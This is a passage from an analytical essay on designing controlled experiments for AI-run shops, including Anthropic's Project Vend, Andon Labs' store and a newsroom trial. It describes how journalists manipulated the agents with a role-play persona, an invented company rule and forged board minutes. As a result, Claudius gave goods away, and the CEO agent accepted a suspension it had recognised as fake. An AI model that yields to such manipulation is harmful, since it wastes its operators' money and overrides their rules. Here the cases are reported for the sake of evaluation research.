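| Notes and customer database | No | Entries from one request remain for the next |

If Sonnet 4.0 ordered stock on Mondays and Sonnet 4.5 on Thursdays, each would have to work with what the other had bought, and the accounts would not show which of them had earned the week's profit.

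To test the effect of CEO approval, the software should randomize each customer request when it arrives, not when Claudius asks Cash for approval. Claudius may refuse some customers because it expects Cash to say no, and randomizing later would leave those refusals out of the trial. Cash decided roughly 900 requests in phase two, so a few months would provide plenty of data. The trial would measure only the effect of approval, since Cash's targets and night-time chats would still affect both groups.

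### When one customer's treatment affects another

Dividing customers at random gives the right answer only if each customer's result depends on that customer's own treatment and not on how the shop treats other people. Statisticians call such dependence on other people's treatment *interference*. In phase one, for example, Claudius gave discount codes to employees who argued for them, and Anthropic reports that Claudius then let many others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them.

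Suppose a new rule forbids discounts. Without it, every customer gets $10 off, and if it covered everyone, nobody would get a discount. The builders apply the rule to a random half of the customers, but half of those customers point to a colleague's discount and Claudius gives them the same $10. The average discount is $5 under the rule and $10 without it, so the trial estimates a saving of $5 per customer, but applying the rule to everyone would save $10 per customer.

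Shared stock can push the estimate the other way. Suppose the fridge holds 60 cans a week, and customers would want 80 at a low price and 50 at a high one. Charging everyone the low price would sell only ten more cans than charging everyone the high price, because the fridge runs out. If the builders charge half the customers each price, the low-price half buys 40 cans, and the other half wants 25 but finds only 20 left. Doubling each half's sales to represent the whole shop gives an estimated gap of 40 cans, four times the true one.

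One customer can also change the outcome for everybody. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how a reporter invented a company rule and told Claudius to stop charging for goods. Every price on the machine then fell to zero. If the newsroom had been divided into two groups at that point, the zero prices would have applied to both.

Anthropic has run one experiment with random assignment, and interference affected the results. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had a Claude agent that bought and sold personal belongings for them over Slack. Four copies of the market ran at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. In these mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average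 than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.

These figures don't measure what would happen if everyone moved from Haiku to Opus. Sellers would gain $2.68 from their own upgrade and lose $2.45 from their buyers' upgrade, so prices would rise by 23 cents if the two effects simply add. A person's advantage came largely from dealing with someone who had a weaker agent, and it would mostly vanish if everyone had Opus.

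Running several copies of the market also came close to showing how the same sale would have gone with a different agent. In one copy a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another an Opus agent sold the same bike, for the same owner and to the same buyer, for $65. Some of that gap may be luck, since each agent negotiated the sale only once. An office shop can't repeat a sale like this, because a customer who has bought a drink in one copy of the shop won't want it again in the other.

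### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to limit spillover between customers is to quote prices in private messages and tie each discount to one customer's Slack identifier. Colleagues will still compare prices in person, though, and moving the haggling out of the public channel changes the shop being studied, because that channel is where the craze for tungsten cubes could spread.

Giving each group its own stock and budget would stop one group from emptying the other's fridge. The builders would then be running two smaller shops, each with less money for a large order.

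They could also measure the interference by applying the rule to a quarter of the customers in some randomly chosen weeks and three quarters in others. If people under the rule get more discounts when most of their colleagues are exempt, discounts are reaching them through those colleagues. Each share needs several weeks of its own, which makes the trial much longer.

The usual remedy is to assign larger groups, such as teams, so that people who talk to one another get the same treatment. This costs precision, because requests from the same group resemble one another. If n requests come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between two requests from the same group, they carry about as much information as

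n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. The correlations in this table are invented.

| What the coin decides | Number of groups | Correlation within a group | 400 requests are worth | Smallest change with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each request | 400 | – | 400 | 14 points |
| Each customer (5 requests) | 80 | 0.3 | 182 | 21 points |
| Each team (50 requests) | 8 | 0.1 | 68 | 34 points |

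The last row is optimistic, since eight teams give a poor estimate of how much teams differ. The builders could therefore reliably detect a rule that cut below-cost quotes from 50 to 30 per cent only if they divided individual requests between set-ups. That is acceptable for the price-checking rule, because researching one customer's quote does little to change the next customer's. But a customer who asks twice may get the rule only once, so the analysis should treat a repeated request as part of the original one. The effects of a ban on discounts spread too easily between requests for this design, so switching the whole shop back and forth between set-ups suits it better.

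### Comparing a machine that changes with one that doesn't

Some changes, such as a new model for ordering stock, need a shop of their own. Suppose the San Francisco shop gets a new model and its average profit rises by $200 a week. Over the same weeks the New York shop keeps the old model and gains $100. The difference-in-differences estimate is

$200 − $100 = $100

The estimate is right only if both shops would have gained the same amount without the change. Nobody can observe this, but it is easier to believe if their profits rose and fell together for months beforehand. It is least believable for a shop that has just opened, whose sales may climb just because employees are discovering it.

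The assumption also depends on whether growth is measured in dollars or percentages. Say San Francisco went from $400 to $600 a week and New York from $100 to $200. If San Francisco would have grown by the same $100 as New York without the new model, the model added $100 a week. If it would have doubled as New York did, it would have reached $800, and the model cost it $200 a week. The analyst should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results, by checking whether the shops grew by similar amounts or similar percentages in the past.

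Subtracting a second shop adds its noise to the estimate. With a weekly standard deviation of $150 and 20 independent weeks on each side of the change, the standard error is

150 × √(4/20) ≈ $67

An estimate of $100 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. If the same events affect both shops, giving their weekly profits a correlation of 0.5, subtracting one from the other removes some of the noise and the standard error falls to $47. In either case, a lasting event in one office, such as a new canteen, would not average out, and with one shop on each side its effect could not be distinguished from the model's.

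### Introducing a change in random order

With several machines, the builders can introduce the change to each one on a different date, in random order. Four machines could change in weeks 6, 11, 16 and 21 of a 25-week trial. The first machine to change can be compared with the three that have not yet changed. Every site eventually gets the improvement, which makes the trial easier to justify to the people running it.

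There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four machines to four dates, so the smallest p-value a randomisation test can give is 1/24, or 0.042. The test gives that value only if the effect is larger under the real assignment than under all 23 others. If the builders did not predict the direction of the effect, the minimum can double to 0.083. With three machines there are only six possible assignments and the minimum is 0.167, while with five there are 120 and the minimum is 0.008.

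Having few machines causes other problems. If one machine sells five times as much as the rest, its good and bad weeks dominate any average in dollars, so it makes sense to measure each machine against its own earlier profit. After week 21 every machine has the change, so no unchanged machine is left for comparison.

A subtler error comes from comparing a machine with one that changed earlier. Suppose machine A changed in week 6, and its weekly benefit grows by $10 each week as its customer database fills. Machine B changes in week 16 and immediately gains $100 a week. A's average weekly profit rises by $50 from weeks 11–15 to weeks 16–20. Subtracting that from B's gain leaves $50, half the real effect. Using only machines that have not yet changed as comparisons avoids the error, but leaves the last machine to change without a comparison.

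### How separate Anthropic's machines were

By December 2025 Anthropic had four machines, as in the example above, with two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. But they were much less separate than the example requires. Anthropic describes a single Claudius that set up shop in new locations under one business name, and it combines the profits in one chart. It mentions no separate notes, budget or CEO for any city. If Claudius learned in London that a supplier was unreliable, it could use that in New York the next day, and a new model or prompt would presumably have reached every machine at once.

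The machines had different customers and different helpers. Anthropic thanks Andon Labs for stocking the fridges, and two named people for doing the same in their own offices. Any difference in results between cities could therefore partly reflect who stocked the machines.

The two San Francisco machines served the same staff, so a discount at one could draw customers from the other, and it is safer to count them as one unit. That leaves three units, which can receive a change in six possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. To run a useful trial, Anthropic would have had to give each city its own copy of Claudius, with its own notes, database, balance and CEO. Even then, a trial of one change introduced in random order could not have met the usual 0.05 threshold unless the company included more offices.

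### Andon Labs' wider network

Andon Labs had a larger set of seven machines, which had served more than 500 people by August 2025, and it had used six models. The models are hard to compare because Andon Labs does not list which model ran where or when, and each model may have run only at certain companies. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Grok, a model from the rival developer xAI, ran some of the real machines and Claude ran others. One machine stood at xAI. If Grok served only xAI's staff and Claude only Anthropic's, a difference in profit could come from the models or the customers, and more weeks of data would not show which.

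Andon Labs may also have assigned models to machines based on earlier results. When an agent running on GPT-5 insisted that it had a nonexistent purchasing tool, Backlund told it that it was missing its "safety and performance targets" and that Andon Labs might replace its model. He may only have been testing its reaction. But if Andon Labs did replace models at machines that were doing badly, the new models would have looked better than they were, because a machine that has just had a very bad month usually improves anyway.

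Rotating the models would break the link between model and company:

| | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Claude | GPT | Grok |
| Company B | GPT | Grok | Claude |
| Company C | Grok | Claude | GPT |

Each model serves every company once and appears once in every period, so a generous company or a slow season affects all three equally. The design assumes that no company is especially good at fooling one particular model, which is doubtful for a company that built one of them. AI developers might object to a competitor's model reading their staff's messages. Each new model would also start with the stock and customer habits left by the previous one.

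### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's San Francisco staff dealt with Claudius in both phases, but the changes between them were gradual and took many months. *Wall Street Journal* journalists tried both set-ups within three weeks, in a trial that started in mid-November 2025. Claudius began that trial with $1,000. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen and no locks, and the journalist Joanna Stern stocked it.

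| | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Management | Claudius alone | Claudius under Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | A human approved each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| Length | About a week | About two weeks |
| Prices at the start | Normal | Free, until Cash stopped the promotion |
| Prices at the end | Everything free | Everything free |

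In the first set-up, only a handful of people could write to Claudius, and it refused to order a PlayStation or cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Goods stayed free after an invented company rule was introduced. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them away.

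The second set-up started well, with Cash ending the promotion and Claudius turning down requests for lower prices. Then the same journalist who had invoked the Soviet Union produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the suspension and everything was free again. The agents had recognised the trick, so better detection alone would not have prevented this.

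The Wall Street Journal puts the loss at more than $1,000 during the first set-up, while its headline says "hundreds of dollars". The return of the PlayStation probably explains most of the gap. The article gives no separate figure for the second set-up, so we can't compare the losses.

Even with both figures, the comparison would be weak evidence about the cause, because the model, the management and the purchasing rule all changed on the same day. The looser purchasing rule gave the newer agents more room to lose money, which could hide an improvement. The journalists had also had a week of practice by then. The first set-up ran with a small group before the crowd arrived, and a fair comparison would expose both set-ups to the same number of people for the same time.

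Both set-ups were strict at first and later became lax, so comparing Claudius's worst days under Sonnet 3.7 with its first days under Sonnet 4.5 favours the newer set-up. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have broken down because its *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once, had filled with conversations and instructions. If so, restarting the old set-up with an empty window might also have made it strict again for a few days, but nobody tried that. Anthropic could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the set-up, at least roughly, by running a second newsroom that started with the newer set-up and then moved to the older one.

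Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, the group that stress-tests its models, told the newspaper that earlier models would have done far worse. The newsroom tried an earlier model, and the runs with both models ended with free goods. Other evidence, such as how long the newer agents resisted, may support his claim, but the article does not establish it.

In the trial, a set-up with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash, two of the main changes in phase two, collapsed within about two weeks when used by new customers who wanted to break it. This makes it more plausible that Project Vend's profits at Anthropic depended partly on employees having lost interest in haggling. But this was one run with unusually determined customers, and the article does not mention the merchandise agent or say which of the other phase-two tools were in place.

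### The 2026 store and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by Luna. No similar store runs beside it without the AI or with a different set-up, so it has no concurrent control, although Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says that the project "is positioned as a controlled experiment".

The store isn't a replication of Project Vend either, because its set-up and starting state are both different. According to Observer, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any in Anthropic's 2025 account, and started with $100,000. It sells books, candles and snacks to the public. Luna estimated the store's operating costs at about $14,300 a month and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. If those costs include the $7,500 rent, the remaining $6,800 is within the range of revenue. The vending machines at Anthropic's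 offices had free space, so the rent may explain more than the agent does about why the fridge was profitable and the store isn't.

The café in Stockholm differs from both. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) reports that its agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, went live on 18 April, days after the store opened. The café serves hot drinks and sandwiches, and sold 10,000 kronor's worth (about $1,068) in its first week. Comparing it with the Claude-run business would not isolate the effect of the model, because the country and the trade also differ.

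*On Running a Real Business*, a page in the voice of the store's agent, Luna, says after 13 days that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and that this will not sustain a three-year lease. Early sales therefore overstate what the same set-up would earn later, and an upgrade made in the first few months could appear to fail only because these customers had stopped coming.

The two businesses are better described as new case studies, because neither repeats a set-up that Anthropic used. They can test whether an agent copes with employees, rent and strangers, which an office fridge could not. Backlund told Observer that he hopes to keep Luna running for the whole lease and will "try new models as they're released". Each upgrade will be another before-and-after comparison in a single shop. Andon Labs could easily improve on that by choosing each upgrade date at random and leaving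 the café's model unchanged in the meantime.

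## Testing combinations of changes in copies of the shop

When Andon Labs upgrades Luna, the store will go through the following weeks only once, with one model, so nobody can observe how it would have done without the upgrade. Because Luna and Claudius are software, their builders can recover part of that missing comparison by starting any number of copies from the same model, instructions, tools and notes. They can't copy the customers, suppliers or staff, and the methods below differ mainly in how they make up for that.

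### Replaying logged requests

In a replay, the analyst takes requests that customers sent to the real shop and gives each one to both the old and new set-ups, along with that day's stock and notes. If the old set-up quotes $20 for a speciality drink and the new one quotes $32, the gap comes from the differences between the set-ups and from randomness in a model's replies. Asking each set-up five times averages out much of the randomness.

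Only the first reply is a fair comparison. In the log, the customer answered the $20 quote by ordering two. If the analyst passes that answer to the new set-up, which quoted $32, the replay will record two sales at a price the customer never accepted. A replay can therefore measure what Claudius quotes, whether it searches beforehand and whether it refuses a discount when first asked. It can't measure sales, profit or how long Claudius holds out against a persistent customer.

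Replay uses the log efficiently because every request goes to both set-ups. If the two set-ups give different results on 30 per cent of requests, replaying 400 requests could detect a change as small as about 8 percentage points in the share of quotes below cost. If the builders divided the 400 requests between the set-ups instead, the smallest detectable change would be about 14 points.

The new set-up may search the web for something the old one never looked up. The log then holds no stored result, and a live search returns today's price, so the analyst should run both set-ups live on the same day and compare their quotes with that day's costs. The logged requests also come from people who chose to use the old shop. A generous Claudius attracted people looking for discounts, and a stricter one would have received a different mix of requests.

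The CEO's approvals suit a replay unusually well, because each of the roughly 900 requests to Seymour Cash led to a single decision. The analyst could send each request five times to Cash's own model and five times to a CEO running on a different model, for 9,000 replies. If each reply took 2,000 output tokens at $25 per million, the output would cost $450. A person would still have to judge a sample of the requests, because otherwise a CEO that refused everything would look best.

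### Branching from a saved state

*Branching* restores the shop's records as they stood on the date of a change and continues each set-up from there. Simulated customers answer Claudius's quotes, since profits can't be compared without customers' responses. Both branches start with the same stock, debts and promises, so carryover from the past can't favour either. The builders can also run each branch ten times to see how much results vary between runs, which they can't see from a single real shop.

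Each copy has to restore the shop's complete state, including Claudius's notes, the customer database, prices, stock, open orders, credits owed and the recent messages the model was reading. According to Anthropic, the notes held figures such as balances and projected cash flow, but a Claudius restored from the notes alone would have no memory of what it promised a customer that morning. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has said whether it saved all this on the dates of the changes. Outsiders have much less to work with, since Anthropic published only an excerpt of the phase-one instructions, with placeholders for the starting balance and Andon Labs' hourly fee.

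The copies must also not influence each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) compares groups of eight cloned agents that converse for 30 rounds against groups that don't converse, and it counts each group, not each agent, as one repeat. By the same logic, ten copies of Claudius that share a Slack channel or a notes file count as one run.

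The simulated customers are the weak point. They can be a formula or another language model instructed to act like an office worker. A model can haggle, but if it gives up sooner than Anthropic's staff did, the test will underestimate what a generous set-up cost the shop. The logs can help because they show how often customers asked for a discount and how often they asked again after a refusal.

### Running a second set-up in the shadow

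A shadow set-up receives the same live messages as the real shop and records what it would have done, but it can't reply, place orders or change prices. Petersson recommended a similar shadow copy to large companies in his interview with *Fortune*.

After an upgrade, the builders of a shop could keep the old set-up running as a shadow. This would show what the old Claudius would have quoted for each week's requests, at that week's prices, without risking the shop's money. Unlike a replay, a shadow needs no stored search results, but it can run no faster than the shop itself.

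The shadow soon diverges from the real shop. Once it refuses a discount that the real shop grants, the two have different cash, stock and customers. The builders can reset the shadow to the real shop's records after every decision, but the test then covers only single decisions, as a replay does. Without these resets, the shadow keeps receiving messages that respond to the real shop's offers rather than its own.

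Petersson's purpose was also different from ours. He wants companies to find out how close an AI is to replacing them, and a list of failures may be enough for that. To estimate the effect of a component, we need a shadow that differs from the real set-up only in that component.

### Trying all 16 combinations

Simulated copies can run at the same time, so the builders can try every combination of old and new components in a full *factorial design*. Running each of the 16 set-ups five times takes 80 runs. As in the switchback trial, lines in the instructions that mention a CEO count as part of the management component.

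The cost depends heavily on the simulation and the model. A Vending-Bench 2 run produces about 60 to 100 million output tokens, so 80 runs would produce 4.8 to 8 billion. LLM Stats, a site that tracks model prices, lists $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $3 for a Google model. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so its price is only a guide. *AutoVend* simulates half a year, and dividing each model's average gain by its gain per dollar gives a rough cost per run, including input tokens.

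| Basis | Cost of one run | Cost of 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 at $25 per million output tokens, input not counted | $1,500–2,500 | $120,000–200,000 |
| Vending-Bench 2 at $3 per million output tokens, input not counted | $180–300 | $14,400–24,000 |
| *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol | about $240 | about $19,000 |
| *AutoVend*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about $20 | about $1,600 |
| *AutoVend*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $3 | about $240 |

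The top figure in the table is more than 13 times the $15,000 in quarterly revenue that Cash wanted from the shop. A single office shop could not justify that cost, but a company planning hundreds of shops might. Time is a smaller obstacle. According to The Decoder, a run of the first Vending-Bench takes five to ten hours, so 80 runs would take 400 to 800 hours in sequence but could finish within a day in parallel.

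The design gets a lot out of its runs because each run helps to estimate every effect. Half of the 80 runs have the new model and half have the old one, and the same is true of the tools, the instructions and the CEO. If runs of one set-up have a standard deviation of $1,500, the average effect of each component has a standard error of

1,500 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ $335

which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about $940 a year. Changing one component at a time would need 200 runs for the same precision, 40 for the old shop and 40 for each of four variants. Interactions are harder to estimate. Each one compares four groups of 20 runs, so its standard error is twice as large, at $671.

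These are average effects over all settings of the other components, but Anthropic's doubts about Cash concern only the finished shop. The comparison for that shop, Y(1,1,1,1) − Y(1,1,1,0), uses ten of the 80 runs, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about $2,700. Someone interested only in the CEO should use all 80 runs on those two set-ups. The full design is for people who don't yet know which component matters, or who suspect that an untried combination would do better. In Liu's tests, for example, the small model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components switched on.

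Eight of the 16 set-ups in the factorial for the real shop use Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic retired in February 2026, according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic may still be able to run that model internally. Anyone else would have to use Sonnet 4.0 as the old model, if it is still available, and would be measuring a different upgrade.

### What half the combinations can't separate

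A half-size design, or *fractional factorial*, uses eight of the 16 set-ups. The usual choice is those with an even number of new components:

| Set-up | Model | Tools | Instructions | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | New | New | Old | Old |
| 3 | New | Old | New | Old |
| 4 | New | Old | Old | New |
| 5 | Old | New | New | Old |
| 6 | Old | New | Old | New |
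| 7 | Old | Old | New | New |
| 8 | New | New | New | New |

Each component is new in four set-ups and old in four, so its average effect can still be estimated. But some interactions can no longer be separated. An interaction between the model and the management appears as a difference between set-ups where those two components match (both old or both new) and set-ups where they don't. They match in set-ups 1, 4, 5 and 8. The tools and the instructions match in exactly the same four, so the design can estimate only the sum of the two interactions. The same is true of the model–tools and instructions–management interactions, and of the model–instructions and tools–management interactions.

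The merging could seriously distort the results in this shop. Backlund remarked that a strict CEO is less necessary with a better model, which implies a negative interaction between model and management. The rule about checking prices probably works better with good research tools, which is a positive interaction between tools and instructions. If these interactions were −$800 and +$800, the design would give an estimate of zero for both.

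Each component's own effect also cannot be separated from the interaction among the other three. Analysts usually assume that such three-way interactions are small, and they often are. But Liu found one of 0.175 among three agent components, about as large as the average contribution of tools (0.177). The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls the result exploratory.

Eight set-ups with ten runs each cost as much to run as 16 with five, and estimate the average effects with the same precision. Using eight leaves fewer different shops to build and check. Stopping after 40 runs would also save money, but the standard errors would be about 40 per cent larger. It's sensible to start with the eight and add the other eight only if a merged estimate turns out large, or if theory suggests that two interactions may be cancelling each other out.

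### Controlled studies of supervisors and teams

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of agent structures relevant to Seymour Cash. They tested every pairing of five structures and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same across structures. Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations. The Anthropic models were Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, the same three that ran Project Vend.

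The structure closest to a CEO is the "centralised" one, in which an orchestrator gives work to several agents and checks what they return.

| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19.2% |
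| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% |

Several agents can research different parts of a financial analysis at once. Making an object in Minecraft takes a short chain of steps, and the team used its budget on messages about those steps. The office tasks are the most like running a shop, and the orchestrator made almost no difference on them.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This would fit Backlund's impression that better models need Cash less. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the threshold term in their analysis was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The rule was still right for 94 per cent of 16 further combinations of model and task. It is little guide to results below the threshold, where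 the orchestrator helped greatly with finance tasks and did harm on command-line tasks.

Supervisors can catch mistakes. Groups of agents that checked one another's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. But a checker helps only if it rejects bad work, and Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused.

The comparison between a CEO and an orchestrator is limited. Cash set targets and approved concessions rather than dividing jobs among workers, and no one in these tasks asked for a discount. The tasks were also short, whereas a CEO's targets might take weeks to show results. The equal token budgets matter too, because Cash used tokens in addition to those Claudius used. A fair test of the structure alone would let Claudius, working without Cash, spend as many tokens as the pair. An owner deciding whether to pay for a CEO would instead compare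 the pair with Claudius on its usual budget and subtract the extra cost from profit.

These results suggest that a CEO probably makes little difference to routine shop work, and less as the shopkeeper improves. They can't show whether Cash lost the shop money.

Anthropic blames some of Cash's failings as CEO on its sharing a model with Claudius, the shopkeeper. Copies of the shop could test this by varying the CEO's model and the shopkeeper's model separately. *EO-Agents* (2026) does this for a system that generates scientific hypotheses, testing all eight ways of assigning GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to its three roles of filter, generator and judge. Six set-ups would be enough for the shop: an older and a newer shopkeeper, each with no CEO, a CEO on the same model as the shopkeeper, or a CEO on another developer's model. Five runs of each would make 30 runs.

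In Kim and colleagues' web research tasks, teams with strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers under a strong one, for all three developers' models. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 0.42, against 0.32 when every agent was strong. This doesn't generalise well, since centralised teams of mixed models averaged 12.6 points below all-strong teams in a separate check of 13 mixtures. Still, the web research result suggests upgrading the shopkeeper before the boss.

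Crossing models with structures is useful only if the results for every combination are reported. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in a simulated supermarket for 180 days, under up to three agent frameworks, but reported only the best run for each model. The reported runs for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 use different frameworks, so a reader can't separate the effect of the model from that of the framework. Reporting the best run also favors models that had more attempts, and GPT-5.5 ran under only one framework. Even if the frameworks were equally good, the best of three runs would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

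### Checking a copy against the shop

These numbers describe the real shop only if the copy behaves like it. Shi and colleagues show how to check a simulator. They set its parameters using records from before an eight-week window, then simulated sales from the real shelves of 67 machines during those weeks. Simulated total sales came within 0.7 per cent of the real figure. For single machines in single weeks, the errors added up to 47 per cent of sales, compared with 56 per cent for a forecast that repeated the previous four weeks. Shi and colleagues did not check how customers respond to prices, which is crucial for Claudius because the new procedures raised prices.

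For Project Vend, the natural check is whether a copy of the shop reproduces the difference between the phases. The analyst would fit the simulated customers to phase-one records only, then run the phase-two set-up without adjusting anything else. The copy should lose money under the old set-up and make money under the new one. It could easily get that one difference right through luck or tuning, so it should also match the details, including the changes in discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits that followed Cash's arrival. A copy whose CEO refuses most requests does not represent this shop, even if its profits look right.

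The real shop went through each phase once, so its result needn't equal the average of the copy's runs, but it should fall within their range. Even if the copy were perfect, the real result would have a 2 in 41 chance (about 5 per cent) of being better than all 40 simulated runs or worse than all of them.

A close match could also mislead, because the real difference between the phases includes the effects of tired customers, extra machines and the laser etcher. If a copy leaves these out and still reproduces the whole difference, either they hardly mattered or the copy exaggerates the effect of the set-up. It would be better to add the outside events to the copy, check that it matches, and then remove them one at a time. If the simulated profit barely falls when customers go on haggling as hard as they did in April, tiredness was not the explanation.

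The builders can also check the copies against the *Wall Street Journal* trial, which they don't need to use for tuning. If the copies are accurate, those of both newsroom set-ups should usually end up giving everything away when dozens of simulated journalists try to get free goods.

### What the copies leave out

Simulated customers don't learn or get bored unless somebody programs them to. The onion contract and the elected human CEO would not have come up in a simulation unless its designers had already thought of them. The copies also lack the staff who remind an agent about its profits or notice an empty fridge.

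These gaps matter more for some changes than for others. A copy can show the effect of a rule about checking prices well, because the effect appears in the next quote. A ban on discounts works partly by changing what customers expect over months, and a copy only reproduces what its designers assumed about that. Zhang and colleagues describe their supermarket as a stress test and warn against using it to forecast a real store's finances.

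Copies can still reduce the testing needed in the real shop. If the CEO's effect is close to zero in every combination, the builders can skip the 16-week switchback. If its sign depends on the model, they should run the switchback with the model they mean to keep.
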